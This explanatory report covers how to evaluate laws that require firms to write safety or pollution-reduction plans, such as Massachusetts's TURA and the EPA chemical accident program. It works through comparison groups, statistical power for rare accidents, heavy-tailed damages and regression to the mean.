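# Evaluating laws that require safety plans when the harm is rare: identification and measurement problems

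## What a planning mandate is and what evaluating one requires

A planning mandate is a law that requires firms to assess their own risks, write a plan for reducing them and follow it, but lets the firms choose the measures. Governments use such laws for hazards that differ from site to site, such as explosions at chemical plants, bacteria in meat and toxic waste from factories. The American rules for chemical plants followed the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide facility in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted its rule in 1992, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a similar one in 1996. Evaluating a planning mandate means finding out whether it reduced the harm that prompted it, and by how much.

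### How planning mandates differ from other rules

Scholars now call these laws management-based regulation, after the title of a 2003 paper by Coglianese and Lazer. Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. At a plant that stores chlorine, a technology rule governs what the plant does, for instance by requiring a certain type of shut-off valve. A performance rule governs what comes out, for instance by capping the pounds of chlorine that may escape in a year. A planning mandate applies earlier, and requires managers to work out how chlorine could escape, decide what to do about it and put the procedures in writing.

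*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (US National Academies, 2018) classifies rules more finely, by whether they require a means or an end and whether they target one contributor to risk (micro) or the overall risk of catastrophe (macro). The labels in quotation marks below are the common ones it lists, and the chlorine examples are illustrations.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
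| Micro | "Prescriptive": fit this valve | "Performance-based": keep leaks from this valve below a limit |
| Macro | "Management-based": run a system for finding and controlling hazards | "General duty/liability": answer for any serious release |

Planning mandates are "macro-means" rules in this scheme. People often call them performance-based because they leave firms so much discretion, but the committee thought this was a mistake because the rules require a management system, not a result. This matters to an evaluator because an inspector's compliance records also show the outcome under a performance rule, but not under a planning mandate. A plant can comply fully with a planning mandate and still explode, or ignore it and run for decades without an accident.

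### What a Massachusetts factory must do

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA) of 1989 is a good example of a planning mandate because its duties are concrete. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace it to a cluster of childhood leukemia cases in Woburn, which many residents blamed on toxic contamination. The activist group MassPIRG looked likely to win a law banning or phasing out many chemicals. Industry negotiated to avoid the bans, and the legislature unanimously passed a planning law instead.

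The state's Department of Environmental Protection, MassDEP, applies the law to companies in listed industries that have ten or more full-time workers and use a listed chemical above a threshold, usually 25,000 pounds a year for chemicals the company manufactures or processes and 10,000 pounds for those it otherwise uses. The limits are much lower for the most hazardous substances. Every year the company pays a fee and reports how much of each chemical it used, wasted, released and shipped in products.

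The company must also write a plan every second year. The statute, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Toxics use reduction plans*, requires it to tell all its employees, six months before the deadline, which chemicals and production units the plan will cover and to ask for suggestions. For each production unit, the company must analyse current and projected chemical use, evaluate technologies, procedures and training that might reduce it, and list the ones it will adopt, with costs, savings and a schedule. The plan must also record why the company turned down any feasible option, according to *TUR Plan Requirements*, training material from the state's Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI).

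A state-certified planner signs the plan. Under the *Code of Massachusetts Regulations*, the planner certifies, among other things, that the plan shows "a good faith and reasonable effort to identify and evaluate" ways of using fewer toxics. The plan stays on the premises, and the state receives a summary.

As Coglianese and Nash note, TURA does not require firms to carry out their plans or meet a target. It therefore lacks the last duty in the usual definition of a planning mandate, although scholars still count it as one. The federal chemical accident rules and the food safety rules include that duty.

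### From the law to the harm

To reduce harm, a planning mandate must work through four steps, any of which can fail: the law leads firms to plan, the plans lead to action, the action lowers the risk, and the lower risk results in fewer injuries, releases or deaths.

The break between plan and action has had the most theoretical attention. Coglianese and Lazer model a firm that faces a cost of planning, C, and a payoff from carrying out the plan, M, which it learns only by planning. Beforehand it has an expectation, E(M). Left alone, the firm plans if E(M) is greater than C and acts on the plan if M turns out positive. It follows that:

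- If E(M) exceeds C and M is positive, the firm plans and acts unprompted, and a mandate adds nothing.
- If E(M) is below C but M would be positive, the firm never looks, yet would act on what it found. A duty to plan is enough. TURA rests on this theory.
- If M is negative, the plan stays on the shelf unless the government also enforces implementation. Coglianese and Lazer suspect that the commonest case combines this with an E(M) below C, so that the firm wants neither to plan nor to act.

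Enforcing implementation can discourage thorough planning, as they show with a small example. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a $1 million saving. E(M) is $100,000, and the firm plans if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million on it. The expected payoff becomes 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or −$100,000, so the firm would rather not plan. If the law makes it plan, it has a reason to leave the $2 million measure out.

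The evidence from Massachusetts on this link is mixed. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 1997 survey in which about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects their planning had identified. Campbell and Levenstein interviewed the planners for *Low Hanging Fruit* and described limited change. These findings can both be true, since the 80% includes facilities that carried out only a few of their projects, and the survey relied on the facilities' own reports.

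Action taken under a plan lowers risk only if management affects the outcome. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, treat this as a precondition for management-based strategies. For rare catastrophes, the National Academies committee conceded that a lower probability of disaster "may not be provable empirically".

An evaluation can stop at any link, and the answer may depend on where it stops. American food safety rules show this well. From the late 1990s federal agencies required meat, poultry and seafood firms to find the points in their process where contamination could enter, and to monitor them. Coglianese and Lazer collected the early results:

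- **Plans.** The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete.
- **Actions.** The Food and Drug Administration found better sanitary practices among seafood processors.
- **Risk.** *Salmonella* in sampled meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product.
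- **Harm.** The combined incidence of illness from seven bacterial pathogens fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

An evaluator would call the program a failure based on the plans alone, but a success based on illness alone. If most plans were as deficient as those 47 (under 1% of plants, and perhaps not typical ones), then either a poor plan still does some good or something else was making food safer. We can't tell which from these figures.

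### The counterfactual

Before-and-after comparisons do not show what would have happened to the same firms over the same period without the law. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge this in a footnote, calling their numbers a limited estimate of before-and-after change with no control for other causes. One of the figures they cite for chemical safety is a 40% fall in the industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997, but half of that period had passed before OSHA adopted its rule.

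The effect of Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA) is similarly hard to isolate. The state reported that its firms cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41% and their toxic emissions by 87% between 1990 and 1999, and it attributed at least part of these reductions to the law. But many other New England states also did better than the national average on emissions without a comparable program.

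Isolating a planning law's effect is difficult even within a single factory. CommonWealth Beacon's *Chemical Reaction* describes a Massachusetts manufacturer, Acushnet, that replaced a toxic degreasing solvent with a cheaper water-based cleaner. The company had already committed to environmental planning when TURA passed, but its director of environmental affairs credits the law with pushing it further. He may well be right, but nobody observed what Acushnet would have done without the law, and it might have found a cheaper cleaner anyway. According to the abstract of *Counterfactual thinking and impact evaluation in environmental policy*, evaluators can infer what would have happened "only indirectly", through designs that control for other causes.

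Such an inference depends on identification, meaning the assumptions under which a difference in the data counts as an effect of the law. Measurement is a separate matter and concerns whether the data are accurate. If Massachusetts had metered every pound of every chemical without error, the 41% would be exact, but evaluators would still not know how much of the fall was due to TURA. Conversely, an evaluator may find an ideal comparison group but rely on data that firms have distorted or left incomplete.

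### Difference-in-differences

Legislatures do not hand out laws by lottery, so evaluators look for firms that the law happened to miss. Difference-in-differences is the basic method. It takes the change among covered firms and subtracts the change among uncovered firms over the same period:

*Effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)*

Here is an invented example, in thousands of pounds of toxic releases per plant per year.

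| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered plants | 100 | 60 |
| Uncovered plants | 80 | 60 |

Covered plants fell by 40 and uncovered plants by 20, so the estimated effect is −40 − (−20) = −20. Comparing covered plants before and after the law overstates the reduction as 40. Comparing the two groups only after the law understates it as zero, because covered plants started out dirtier.

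The estimate relies on the parallel trends assumption, that covered and uncovered plants would have changed in the same way without the law. In the example, it means covered plants would have dropped from 100 to 80 on their own. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe what covered plants would have done without the law. Evaluators can check whether the two groups had similar trends in the years before the law. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though still not proven.

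The history of TURA suggests how it could fail. The public anger that produced the law might have pushed Massachusetts factories to clean up even if the bill had not passed. In the example, the law's true effect is −10 if local pressure alone would have cut covered plants' releases by 30, and zero if it would have cut them by 40. The four numbers in the table are the same in both cases.

The assumption that covered and uncovered plants would have changed alike also has to specify a unit. Uncovered plants fell by 20 thousand pounds, or 25%. If covered plants would have fallen by the same percentage rather than the same number of pounds, they would have reached 75 thousand pounds, and the effect shrinks to −15 thousand. When the groups start at different levels and the uncovered group changes, the assumption cannot hold in both pounds and percentages, so an evaluator has to choose one and defend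 the choice.

Real laws sometimes make the comparison possible. Fourteen states adopted pollution prevention planning programs in the 1990s and the rest did not, so Lori Bennear, an environmental policy researcher, could compare plants across states. She found that reported releases fell more where planning was mandatory.

### Why the laws that most need evaluating are hard to evaluate

Having fourteen states and a yearly figure in pounds for each plant is about as good as the data get. The data are usually worse because of the reasons governments choose planning mandates.

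Coglianese and Lazer argue that this choice depends on what a regulator can easily find out. If it can measure the harmful output, it should set a limit. If firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, it can prescribe equipment. A planning mandate makes most sense when neither is possible. Chemical accidents fit this description. No laboratory test shows whether a plant handles its chemicals safely, accidents are already rare, and OSHA's rule alone covers more than 25,000 very different facilities.

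Bennear reached a similar conclusion with a formal model, which Stavins and Miller summarise in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, their final report on an EPA research grant. In the model, planning mandates are likely to cost less than the alternatives for the same reduction in risk when firms vary widely, when the risk is uncertain or hard to measure, and when the agency would need a great deal of information to use ordinary rules. They may be most useful where the regulator can easily observe planning effort but not the reduction in risk.

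Each of these conditions also hampers the evaluator. If the regulator cannot measure the risk, an evaluator ten years later will have no series of risk measurements to use. Firms that differ too much for a common equipment rule are also poor comparisons for one another. Because each firm chooses its own measures, there is no standard action to count. Congressional auditors found that meat inspectors were not consistently recording repeat violations, and Coglianese and Lazer suggest that this was partly because every violation depended on that plant's plan.

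Bennear's argument applies where planning effort and risk reduction go together, so that more of one brings more of the other. That may be a fair assumption for a legislator choosing among instruments. An evaluator cannot rely on it, because inferring that risk fell from counts of plans, audits and training hours assumes the link that the evaluation is supposed to test.

Unsurprisingly, the evidence is thin. Bennear and Coglianese, in *Evaluating Environmental Policies*, found systematic evaluations of environmental policy remarkably scarce compared with those in medicine, education or transport safety. The National Academies committee, looking at high-hazard industries in 2018, still found no systematic research on which types of regulation work under which conditions.

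### The evaluator's questions

1. Which harm should the law reduce, and at which link in the chain will the evaluation stop?
2. How often does that harm occur without the law, and could the available data show a plausible effect?
3. Which uncovered firms can stand in for the covered ones, and why did the law miss them?
4. When did firms start to respond, which may be before their duty began?
5. Are the figures accurate, and did the law itself change what firms report?
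6. If the harm is too rare to count, what can replace it, and what ties the replacement to the harm?
7. Did firms become safer, or did dangerous ones close, move or switch to a different hazard?
8. What else changed at the same time?

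## Checking whether the data could show an effect on rare accidents

Before looking for a comparison group, an evaluator should work out whether accidents are frequent enough for any comparison to detect an effect. If they are not, the study will probably find no effect even if the law works, and legislators may take that as proof that the law failed. To check this, the evaluator needs only the number of facilities and guesses at the base rate and the size of the effect.

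### How much exposure a study needs

The usual model for accident counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady rate. If plants average r accidents per plant per year and the evaluator observes T facility-years, the expected count is rT. The variance is also rT, so the standard deviation is √(rT). A group of plants with an expected count of 25 will have fewer than 20 or more than 30 accidents about a quarter of the time by chance.

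Suppose uncovered plants have a rate of r₀ and covered plants a rate of r₁, and the evaluator observes each group for T facility-years. The difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of √((r₀ + r₁)/T). For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to pass the test (z_α/2), plus 0.84 so that it passes four times in five (z_β). Solving for T gives:

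*T = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (r₀ + r₁) / (r₀ − r₁)²*

If the base rate is 1 accident per 100 facility-years and the law halves it, T is 7.85 × 0.015 / 0.000025, or about 4,700 facility-years in each group. If the base rate is 1 per 10,000 facility-years, T is about 471,000 facility-years.

Both studies end up with the same number of accidents, about 47 among uncovered plants and 24 among covered ones. So detecting a 50% reduction takes roughly 70 accidents, however long they take to happen. Detecting a 25% reduction takes about 385, and a 10% reduction about 2,800.

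These figures are for a study that compares the groups only after the law. Difference-in-differences also uses accidents from before the law, so it relies on four noisy accident counts instead of two. If both groups start at 1 accident per 100 facility-years, detecting a halving of the rate takes about 11,000 facility-years for each count, or 44,000 in all, compared with 9,400 for the simpler study.

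### What the US chemical accident record could show

EPA's 1996 chemical accident rule, the Risk Management Program, applies to facilities that hold large amounts of listed chemicals. They must report accidents that cause death, injury, property damage, evacuation, sheltering in place or environmental damage off site. The latest counts, in EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), are 147 accidents at 12,396 facilities in 2014 and 81 at 11,510 facilities in 2023. The 2023 figures work out at one accident per 142 facility-years. (The document also gives the same two counts for Program 3 alone, the tier with the most duties, so the rate for all facilities may be somewhat higher.)

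The same proposal reports 335 accidents with off-site impacts over the ten years. According to EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* for the program's 2024 amendments, about 11,740 facilities had 488 reportable accidents from 2016 to 2020. Twelve employees died in separate accidents, and one accident killed six emergency responders.

Now imagine that the program covered only half of today's facilities and that the other half made a fair comparison. In reality it covers them all, which is a problem of its own. The formula gives these requirements for detecting a halving:

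| Outcome | Facility-years per event | Facility-years needed in each group | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reportable accident | 142 | 6,700 | 1.2 |
| Accident with off-site impact | 344 | 16,200 | 3 |
| Accident that killed an employee | 4,900 | 230,000 | 40 |
| Accident that killed several people | 58,700 | 2.8 million | 480 |

The rate in the last row is based on a single accident, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 10,000 facility-years to one per 2 million. A national study could quickly detect a halving of all reportable accidents, but it would need about 37 years to detect a 10% reduction. Even with the uncertainty in the last row, it has no realistic chance of detecting an effect on the kind of accident that prompted the law.

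Even the most common of these outcomes is too rare at a single plant to show an effect. Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006), in *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems*, used an earlier round of reports, in which 15,430 facilities had 1,970 accidents over five years, or about one per facility every 40 years. They concluded that nobody can verify a plant's safety management system from its own record of such accidents.

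Data from a single state can also be too sparse to show whether a rule reduces accidents. New Jersey requires refineries and chemical plants to review safer technologies. In 2019, EPA compared accident rates in places with such rules against national rates, saw no improvement, and cited this to help justify repealing a similar federal requirement. In 2022, it decided that New Jersey's zero to two accidents a year were too few to support a conclusion.

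I think the second judgment is plainly right.

The impact analysis lists 23 New Jersey refineries and chemical plants of the relevant kind. At the national rate for those sectors, about one accident per 37 facility-years, they would together have an accident about every 19 months. Even if the evaluator knew the national rate exactly, it would take about 40 years to detect that New Jersey's rate had fallen to half of it.

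In 2026 the EPA proposed dropping most of the safer-technology duties it had restored in 2024, partly because no specific data show that they reduce accidents. The data could not have shown a reduction, because the accident figures end in 2023 and facilities do not have to comply with the duties until May 2027.

A null result means more when the counts are large. Rosenthal and colleagues report that Elliott found no significant trend in the program's accidents between 1995 and 1999. With nearly 400 accidents a year, the data would probably have shown a 20% fall between the first year and the last. OSHA had projected that its 1992 rule would cut risk by 80% in its sixth to tenth years. The flat trend makes a cut of that size hard to believe, but accidents might otherwise have risen, and there was no comparison group to check this.

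### What a quiet period shows

If no accidents occur in n facility-years, the rule of three gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/n on the accident rate r per facility-year. This is because the chance of seeing no accidents is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn reaches about 3.

EPA's table of on-site harm shows no deaths among the public in 2016–2020, a period of about 58,700 facility-years. The upper limit on the rate of accidents that kill a member of the public on site is therefore one per 19,600 facility-years. At that rate, the whole program would have three such accidents every five years on average, so the absence of deaths in 2016–2020 is compatible with a rate that high.

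An evaluator usually wants to know something slightly different, which is how far a quiet period should raise confidence in the law. The likelihood ratio answers this. It is the probability of the quiet period if the law works, divided by its probability if the law does nothing:

*Likelihood ratio = e^((r₀ − r₁)T)*

Suppose a disaster would strike somewhere in the country once every 50 years on average, and a law might halve that rate. Ten years without a disaster are e^0.1, or about 1.11, times as likely if the law halves the rate as if it has no effect. Someone who gave the law a 50% chance of working should now give it 52.5%. If one disaster happens in those ten years, the ratio is multiplied by r₁/r₀, the rate with the law divided by the rate without it, which is one half. Confidence in the law then drops to about 36%. That is a bigger change, but it is far from proof of failure, since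 a law that halves the rate still lets half the disasters happen.

If no disasters occurred, it would take 300 years to reach a ratio of 20. Even if the law halved the risk, the chance of going that long without a disaster would be only 5%.

Five years without an accident is also very weak evidence that a plant is safe. EPA notes that the 662 facilities facing the strictest of the 2024 duties had 184 accidents in 2019–2023, so about 72% had none, and argues that the duties would burden plants that are not having accidents. But if all 662 were equally dangerous and the 184 accidents were scattered among them at random, about 76% would have had none.

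### Clustering

Accidents tend to cluster more than the Poisson model assumes. Statisticians call this overdispersion and measure it by the ratio of the variance to the mean, which is 1 for a Poisson count. The required exposure rises in proportion to this ratio, so a ratio of 2 doubles it from 4,700 facility-years to 9,400.

EPA's yearly counts for 2016–2020 were 127, 109, 92, 100 and 60. Their variance is about six times their mean, mostly because the counts trended downward. Measured around a straight-line trend, the variance is only about 1.4 times the mean, but five counts are too few to estimate that ratio precisely.

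Lasting differences in risk between plants raise the variance of accident counts, relative to the mean, most where accidents are common. Refineries that use hydrogen fluoride to make gasoline averaged 1.42 reportable accidents each over 2014–2023. If the standard deviation of risk across those refineries equals their average risk, the variance of their ten-year counts is 2.4 times the mean. For the program as a whole, where a plant might average 0.07 accidents in ten years, the same relative spread in risk gives a ratio of only 1.07.

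Shocks that hit every plant in a state at once, such as a hurricane or a recession, are worse because adding plants does not average them out. Suppose a law covers one state, a second state serves as the comparison, and such shocks move each state's accident rate by 20% in a typical year. Even with an unlimited number of plants, a single year's comparison would have at most about 60% power to detect a halving of the accident rate, so the evaluator needs more states or more years.

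### When one disaster dominates the total

The analysis so far has counted every accident equally. Legislators care more about deaths and damage. An evaluation could add those up instead, but their distributions have heavy tails, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total.

In the 1990s data that Rosenthal and colleagues reproduce, people other than employees received medical treatment 6,057 times after accidents, and 4,624 of those treatments followed a single accident. If we split the facilities into two groups with identical risk and divided the other treatments equally between them, the group with the big accident would have 5,340 treatments and the other would have 717. If a law with no effect covered only one group, it would appear to have cut treatments by 87% or multiplied them by about seven, depending on which group had the accident.

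If a law makes accidents rarer without changing their severity, detecting the effect in total damage takes 1 + (s/m)² times as much exposure as detecting it in accident counts, where m is the mean damage per accident and s is the standard deviation. On-site property damage in the same data averaged $0.53 million per accident, with a standard deviation of $6.64 million, so the multiplier is about 159. Detecting a halving of property damage would take over a million facility-years in each group, or some 185 years in the imaginary half-and-half program. These estimates are probably too low, because a sample that happens to lack the worst accidents understates the standard deviation.

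A missing record can distort a damage total as much as an extreme one. EPA's total for 2019 is $611 million from 100 accidents, but it leaves out the explosion at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery that June, because the company deregistered the unit before its next report was due. One estimate put the refinery's loss at $300 million. Including the explosion would raise the year's accident count by 1% and its damage by about half.

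Because accident costs are heavy-tailed, it is also hard to tell which facilities are dangerous. Six of the 43 hydrogen fluoride refineries accounted for 89% of that group's accident costs in 2014–2023. EPA tentatively concludes from this that most of the refineries manage their risks effectively. That may be true, but with costs this uneven, a few refineries would account for most of the total even if all 43 were equally well run.

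### Why weak studies exaggerate

Low power raises the risk of missing a real effect. It also distorts the effects that studies do find, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance when the data are noisy. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a type M (magnitude) error. They measure it by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect. At 80% power the ratio is 1.12, which is harmless, but exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%. When power falls below 10%, significant estimates also start to have the wrong sign fairly often, which they call a type S error.

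Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter first. Other research suggests that such differences are really well under 1 point, but in a survey of that size, the observed gap would have to be at least 6.5 points to be statistically significant. Even if the true difference were a full point, significant estimates would overstate its size eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

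An evaluation of a planning mandate can easily have the same problem. Suppose a law cuts accidents by 25% from a base rate of 1 per 100 facility-years, and an evaluator has 2,000 facility-years in each group. The expected counts are 20 and 15, and the difference of 5 has a standard error of about 6. Power is roughly 14%. A significant result requires a gap of about 12 accidents, say 20 against 8, which is a reduction of nearly 60%. The average significant estimate is a reduction of about 73%, almost three times the true effect. If several states ran studies like this and journals published only the significant results, the published estimates would be similar to one another and much larger than the effect in any state.

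*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these ratios help with neither designing studies nor interpreting results, and that it is better to test whether an effect exceeds some minimum worth caring about. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, says that he would not typically use the ratios because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance. The selection problem remains whichever tool an evaluator uses. Testing against a minimum also needs more data. If a law halves accidents, showing that it cuts them by at least a fifth takes about twice as much exposure as showing that it cuts them at all.

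### Getting more out of rare accidents

The simplest response is to pool years, as EPA does when it averages accidents over five years. Pooling adds exposure, but it delays the answer and assumes a steady rate, which may not hold. Reportable accidents fell from about 26 per 1,000 facilities a year in the late 1990s to 7 per 1,000 in 2023, so an average across that period would be too low for the early years and too high for the recent ones.

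More recent figures may show the opposite trend. Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* reports that accidents rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025, according to a count by the nonprofit Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility based on incident reports to the Chemical Safety Board. This rise and the fall in EPA's figures are both too large to attribute easily to Poisson variation. The two sets of figures cover different years and come from different registers, so merging them would obscure any real changes.

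Another response is to widen the outcome from deaths to all reportable accidents, or even to near misses. This works only if the law affects the added events too; otherwise, they make the study weaker. Rosenthal and colleagues calculate that the average facility in the program had about three recordable work injuries a year, over a hundred times its rate of reportable chemical accidents. Most of those injuries have nothing to do with chemical releases, and a reportable accident causes only about one injury on average. A law that halved chemical accidents and did nothing else would therefore lower total injuries by about 0.4%. Detecting that drop would take about 290,000 facility-years in each group, compared with 1,800 if the study counted chemical accidents directly.

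Rosenthal and colleagues propose a case-control design, which uses the rare accidents more efficiently because it doesn't need data on a huge number of facility-years without accidents. Researchers would take perhaps 100 facilities that had an accident and 100 similar ones that did not, and compare how the two groups manage safety. If 40% of the accident-free facilities had some practice and only 20% of the others did, a study of this size would have nearly 90% power to detect the difference. It would show which practices are associated with fewer accidents, but the evaluator would still have to find out whether the law caused facilities to adopt them.

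The remaining option is to use outside information about how large the effect is likely to be. Gelman and Carlin recommend basing the assumed effect on earlier research, not on the study's own estimate. A Bayesian analysis combines the outside information with the study's estimate, weighting each by its precision. Suppose the weak study above reports a 73% reduction with a standard error of 30 points. An evaluator who expected a 10% reduction, give or take 15 points, would end up at 23%, while one who expected 40%, with the same margin, would end up at 47%.

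Both answers are more plausible than 73%, but they differ mainly because the evaluators started with different beliefs. There is little good research on planning mandates to base a starting belief on, and official forecasts are a poor substitute. For example, an evaluator who had started from OSHA's projected 80% cut, again give or take 15 points, and then found no difference in a study this small would still have reported a reduction of nearly two-thirds.

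## Choosing a comparison group when adopters choose themselves

An evaluator with enough accident or pollution data to detect an effect still needs a comparison group. Using firms in states without the law can mislead, because a state that passes a planning mandate usually has a reason for doing so, and that reason may itself affect pollution or accidents. Economists call this problem policy endogeneity. Besley and Case (2000) argue in *Unnatural Experiments?* that if states set policy in response to their own economic and political conditions, evaluators have to identify those conditions and control for them.

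### How the reason for adopting biases the estimate

The direction of the bias depends on why the state acted.

| Why the state adopted | What would probably have happened without the law | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Residents care more about pollution | Firms clean up faster than elsewhere | Overstates the law's benefit |
| Pollution was rising steadily | It keeps rising | Understates the benefit |
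| A disaster, or a few unusually bad years | The figures fall back towards normal | Overstates the benefit |
| Firms there could comply cheaply | Nothing unusual | Right for the adopters, too high for other states |

There is good evidence that greener states act first. Most federal environmental laws let a state apply to run the program itself. *Endogenous Decentralization in Federal Environmental Policies* (Chang, Sigman and Traub, 2007) found that states with greener preferences took over sooner for both water pollution and hazardous waste. It also cites a study of Californian cities that took over the regulation of underground storage tanks from their counties. Those cities enforced the rules more strictly, but the study attributed this to the kind of cities that took over rather than to the takeover itself.

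Greener politics could also bias the estimate the other way. If firms in a green state have already made the cheap reductions, their releases may fall more slowly than elsewhere, and the law will look less effective than it is.

The last row of the table comes from Rasmusen (1998). *Observed Choice and Optimism in Estimating the Effects of Government Policies* argues that governments use a policy more where it costs less, so an analyst who assumes all places are alike will overestimate its net benefit. This bias matters most to a legislator who wants to copy another state's law.

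Several of these reasons can apply to the same law. A leukemia cluster, activists and industry all shaped the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act, and an evaluator can't tell the direction of the net bias from that history.

### Fourteen states with mandatory planning

The best-known evaluation of planning mandates is Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007). She compared the 14 planning states with the rest, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), the public register of toxic releases. She tested whether covered plants released fewer pounds of toxic chemicals, reported fewer chemicals, or did more to prevent pollution at its source.

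Stavins and Miller report that covered plants cut their releases by 30% more than uncovered plants and were much more likely to take up pollution prevention. They don't give a baseline for the 30%, so its size is unclear. If uncovered plants cut their releases by 20%, "30% more" could mean that covered plants cut theirs by 26% or by 50%.

Bennear controlled for state residents' environmental preferences, other regulations, plant and firm characteristics, and changes over time. These controls address the most obvious objection, that green states have both planning laws and cleaner factories. They account less well for a state's reasons for adopting this kind of law in particular. Chang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between how soon a state took over the water program and how soon it took over the hazardous waste program, so a general measure of greenness would miss much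 of what leads a state to adopt a particular policy. It would also miss a sudden burst of public anger, such as the one in Massachusetts, unless the measure changed with it.

The 14 states also required plants to file public progress reports, and four of them made plants disclose how much of each chemical they used. The 30% is therefore an estimate of the combined effect of planning and disclosure. Fear of bad publicity could account for part of it, and the comparison can't separate that part from the effect of planning.

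### Programs in nearly every state

Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied state pollution prevention programs more broadly. They followed 6,486 manufacturing plants that reported to the TRI every year from 1988 to 2003, so the sample includes only plants that survived the whole period. They concluded that adopting a program cut a plant's average releases by 11 to 15%. Their main results are 11% for all releases and about 18% for chemicals that the Clean Air Act does not regulate.

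The programs in Bui and Kapon's data offered technical help, seminars, grants and awards, or imposed filing fees and penalties for failing to report. None of their six categories includes a duty to plan, so their study does not replicate Bennear's. But they report that 48 states had some kind of program by May 1991, which means many of Bennear's uncovered plants had access to help or faced fees. Her 30% is therefore closer to the effect of adding mandatory planning to a weaker program than to the effect of planning alone.

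Bui and Kapon argue that the timing of states' adoption was exogenous, meaning unrelated to anything else that was changing plants' releases. They point out that EPA published the first usable TRI figures, for 1988, in October 1990. By then 27 states had already adopted programs, so they could hardly have been reacting to those figures. Most of the rest adopted programs before the second year's figures came out.

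This rules out a response to the TRI, but a state can know that it has a pollution problem without the TRI, as the residents of Woburn did. Bui and Kapon recognise this and add a Hausman test, which checks whether the estimate changes when they use only the variation in adoption predicted by a state's ratio of debt to revenue. They found no sign of endogeneity. However, the test assumes that state debt is related to toxic releases only through these programs, which is doubtful if a declining industrial base leads to both more debt and less pollution.

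They also ran a falsification test, pretending that each state had adopted its program earlier than it did. If releases had already been falling faster in states that were about to adopt, the test would have shown an effect. It showed none, whether the false date was one, two, three or four years early.

That result is reassuring, but there are very few data from before adoption. The clearest reductions were in states that adopted before 1990, where all releases fell by about 28%. Those states supplied 57,409 plant-years after the year of adoption and only 1,692 before it. Since the data begin in 1988, all 1,692 must come from that year, in states that adopted in 1989, so they cannot show a trend before adoption. States that adopted after 1990 have more data from before adoption, but their estimated reduction was 9% with a standard error of 17.5 points, which is compatible with a large reduction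 or a substantial increase.

### When the law also helps the comparison group

Firms in one state can learn from programs in another. A chemical company that finds a cheaper solvent in Massachusetts may use it at its plant in Ohio, or a supplier may sell the idea to competitors. The comparison group then improves because of the law, and difference-in-differences understates the law's effect. If uncovered plants cut their releases by 20,000 pounds but would have cut them by only 12,000 without this spillover, subtracting the full 20,000 makes the estimated effect 8,000 pounds too small.

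Bui and Kapon tried to measure this by calculating, for each plant, the share of same-industry plants in other states that had access to a state program offering information. A rise of 10 percentage points in this share was associated with a fall of about 10% in the plant's own releases, and about 18% for chemicals not covered by the Clean Air Act. The estimated effect was nearly twice as large in late-adopting states as in early ones. Bui and Kapon suggest that information from elsewhere adds less where a plant already has a local program.

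These effects are large, perhaps too large to be spillovers alone. An industry's share rose as more states adopted programs, while industries were also changing their technology for other reasons. Bui and Kapon's model allows for permanent differences between industries and for national changes in each year, but not for an industry that was cleaning up faster than others anyway. If such industries were concentrated in states that adopted early, the estimated spillover would include some of their progress.

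If their account is right, choosing a more distant comparison group would not help much, because they found that information travelled mainly within industries and that sharing a border mattered less. An evaluator could instead compare industries with many plants in adopting states to industries with few, but different industries make poor comparisons for other reasons.

### Laws passed after a disaster

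Legislators often act after a run of accidents, and such a run is usually followed by fewer accidents whether or not anyone passes a law. This is regression to the mean. A place that has just had an unusually bad few years probably had both a higher underlying risk and some bad luck, and the bad luck is unlikely to repeat.

Suppose 100 similar counties average 4 serious chemical accidents every five years. One county has 10, passes a planning law, and has 6 in the next five years. A before-and-after comparison gives a 40% reduction. Difference-in-differences does not help, because the other counties averaged 4 in both periods, so there is no change to subtract.

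Ezra Hauer, a road safety researcher, developed a correction for the same problem at road junctions, which authorities tend to rebuild after a cluster of crashes. His empirical Bayes method estimates how many accidents to expect without the change by combining the county's own count, x, with the average for similar counties, μ:

*Expected count = wμ + (1 − w)x, where w = μ/(μ + V)*

V is the variance of the counties' underlying rates. Because chance alone gives a Poisson count a variance equal to its mean, the evaluator can estimate V by subtracting the mean count from the variance of the counts. If the 100 counts have a variance of 6, then V is 6 − 4 = 2 and w is two-thirds. The county's expected count is (2/3 × 4) + (1/3 × 10) = 6. It had 6 accidents, so there is no sign that the law had an effect.

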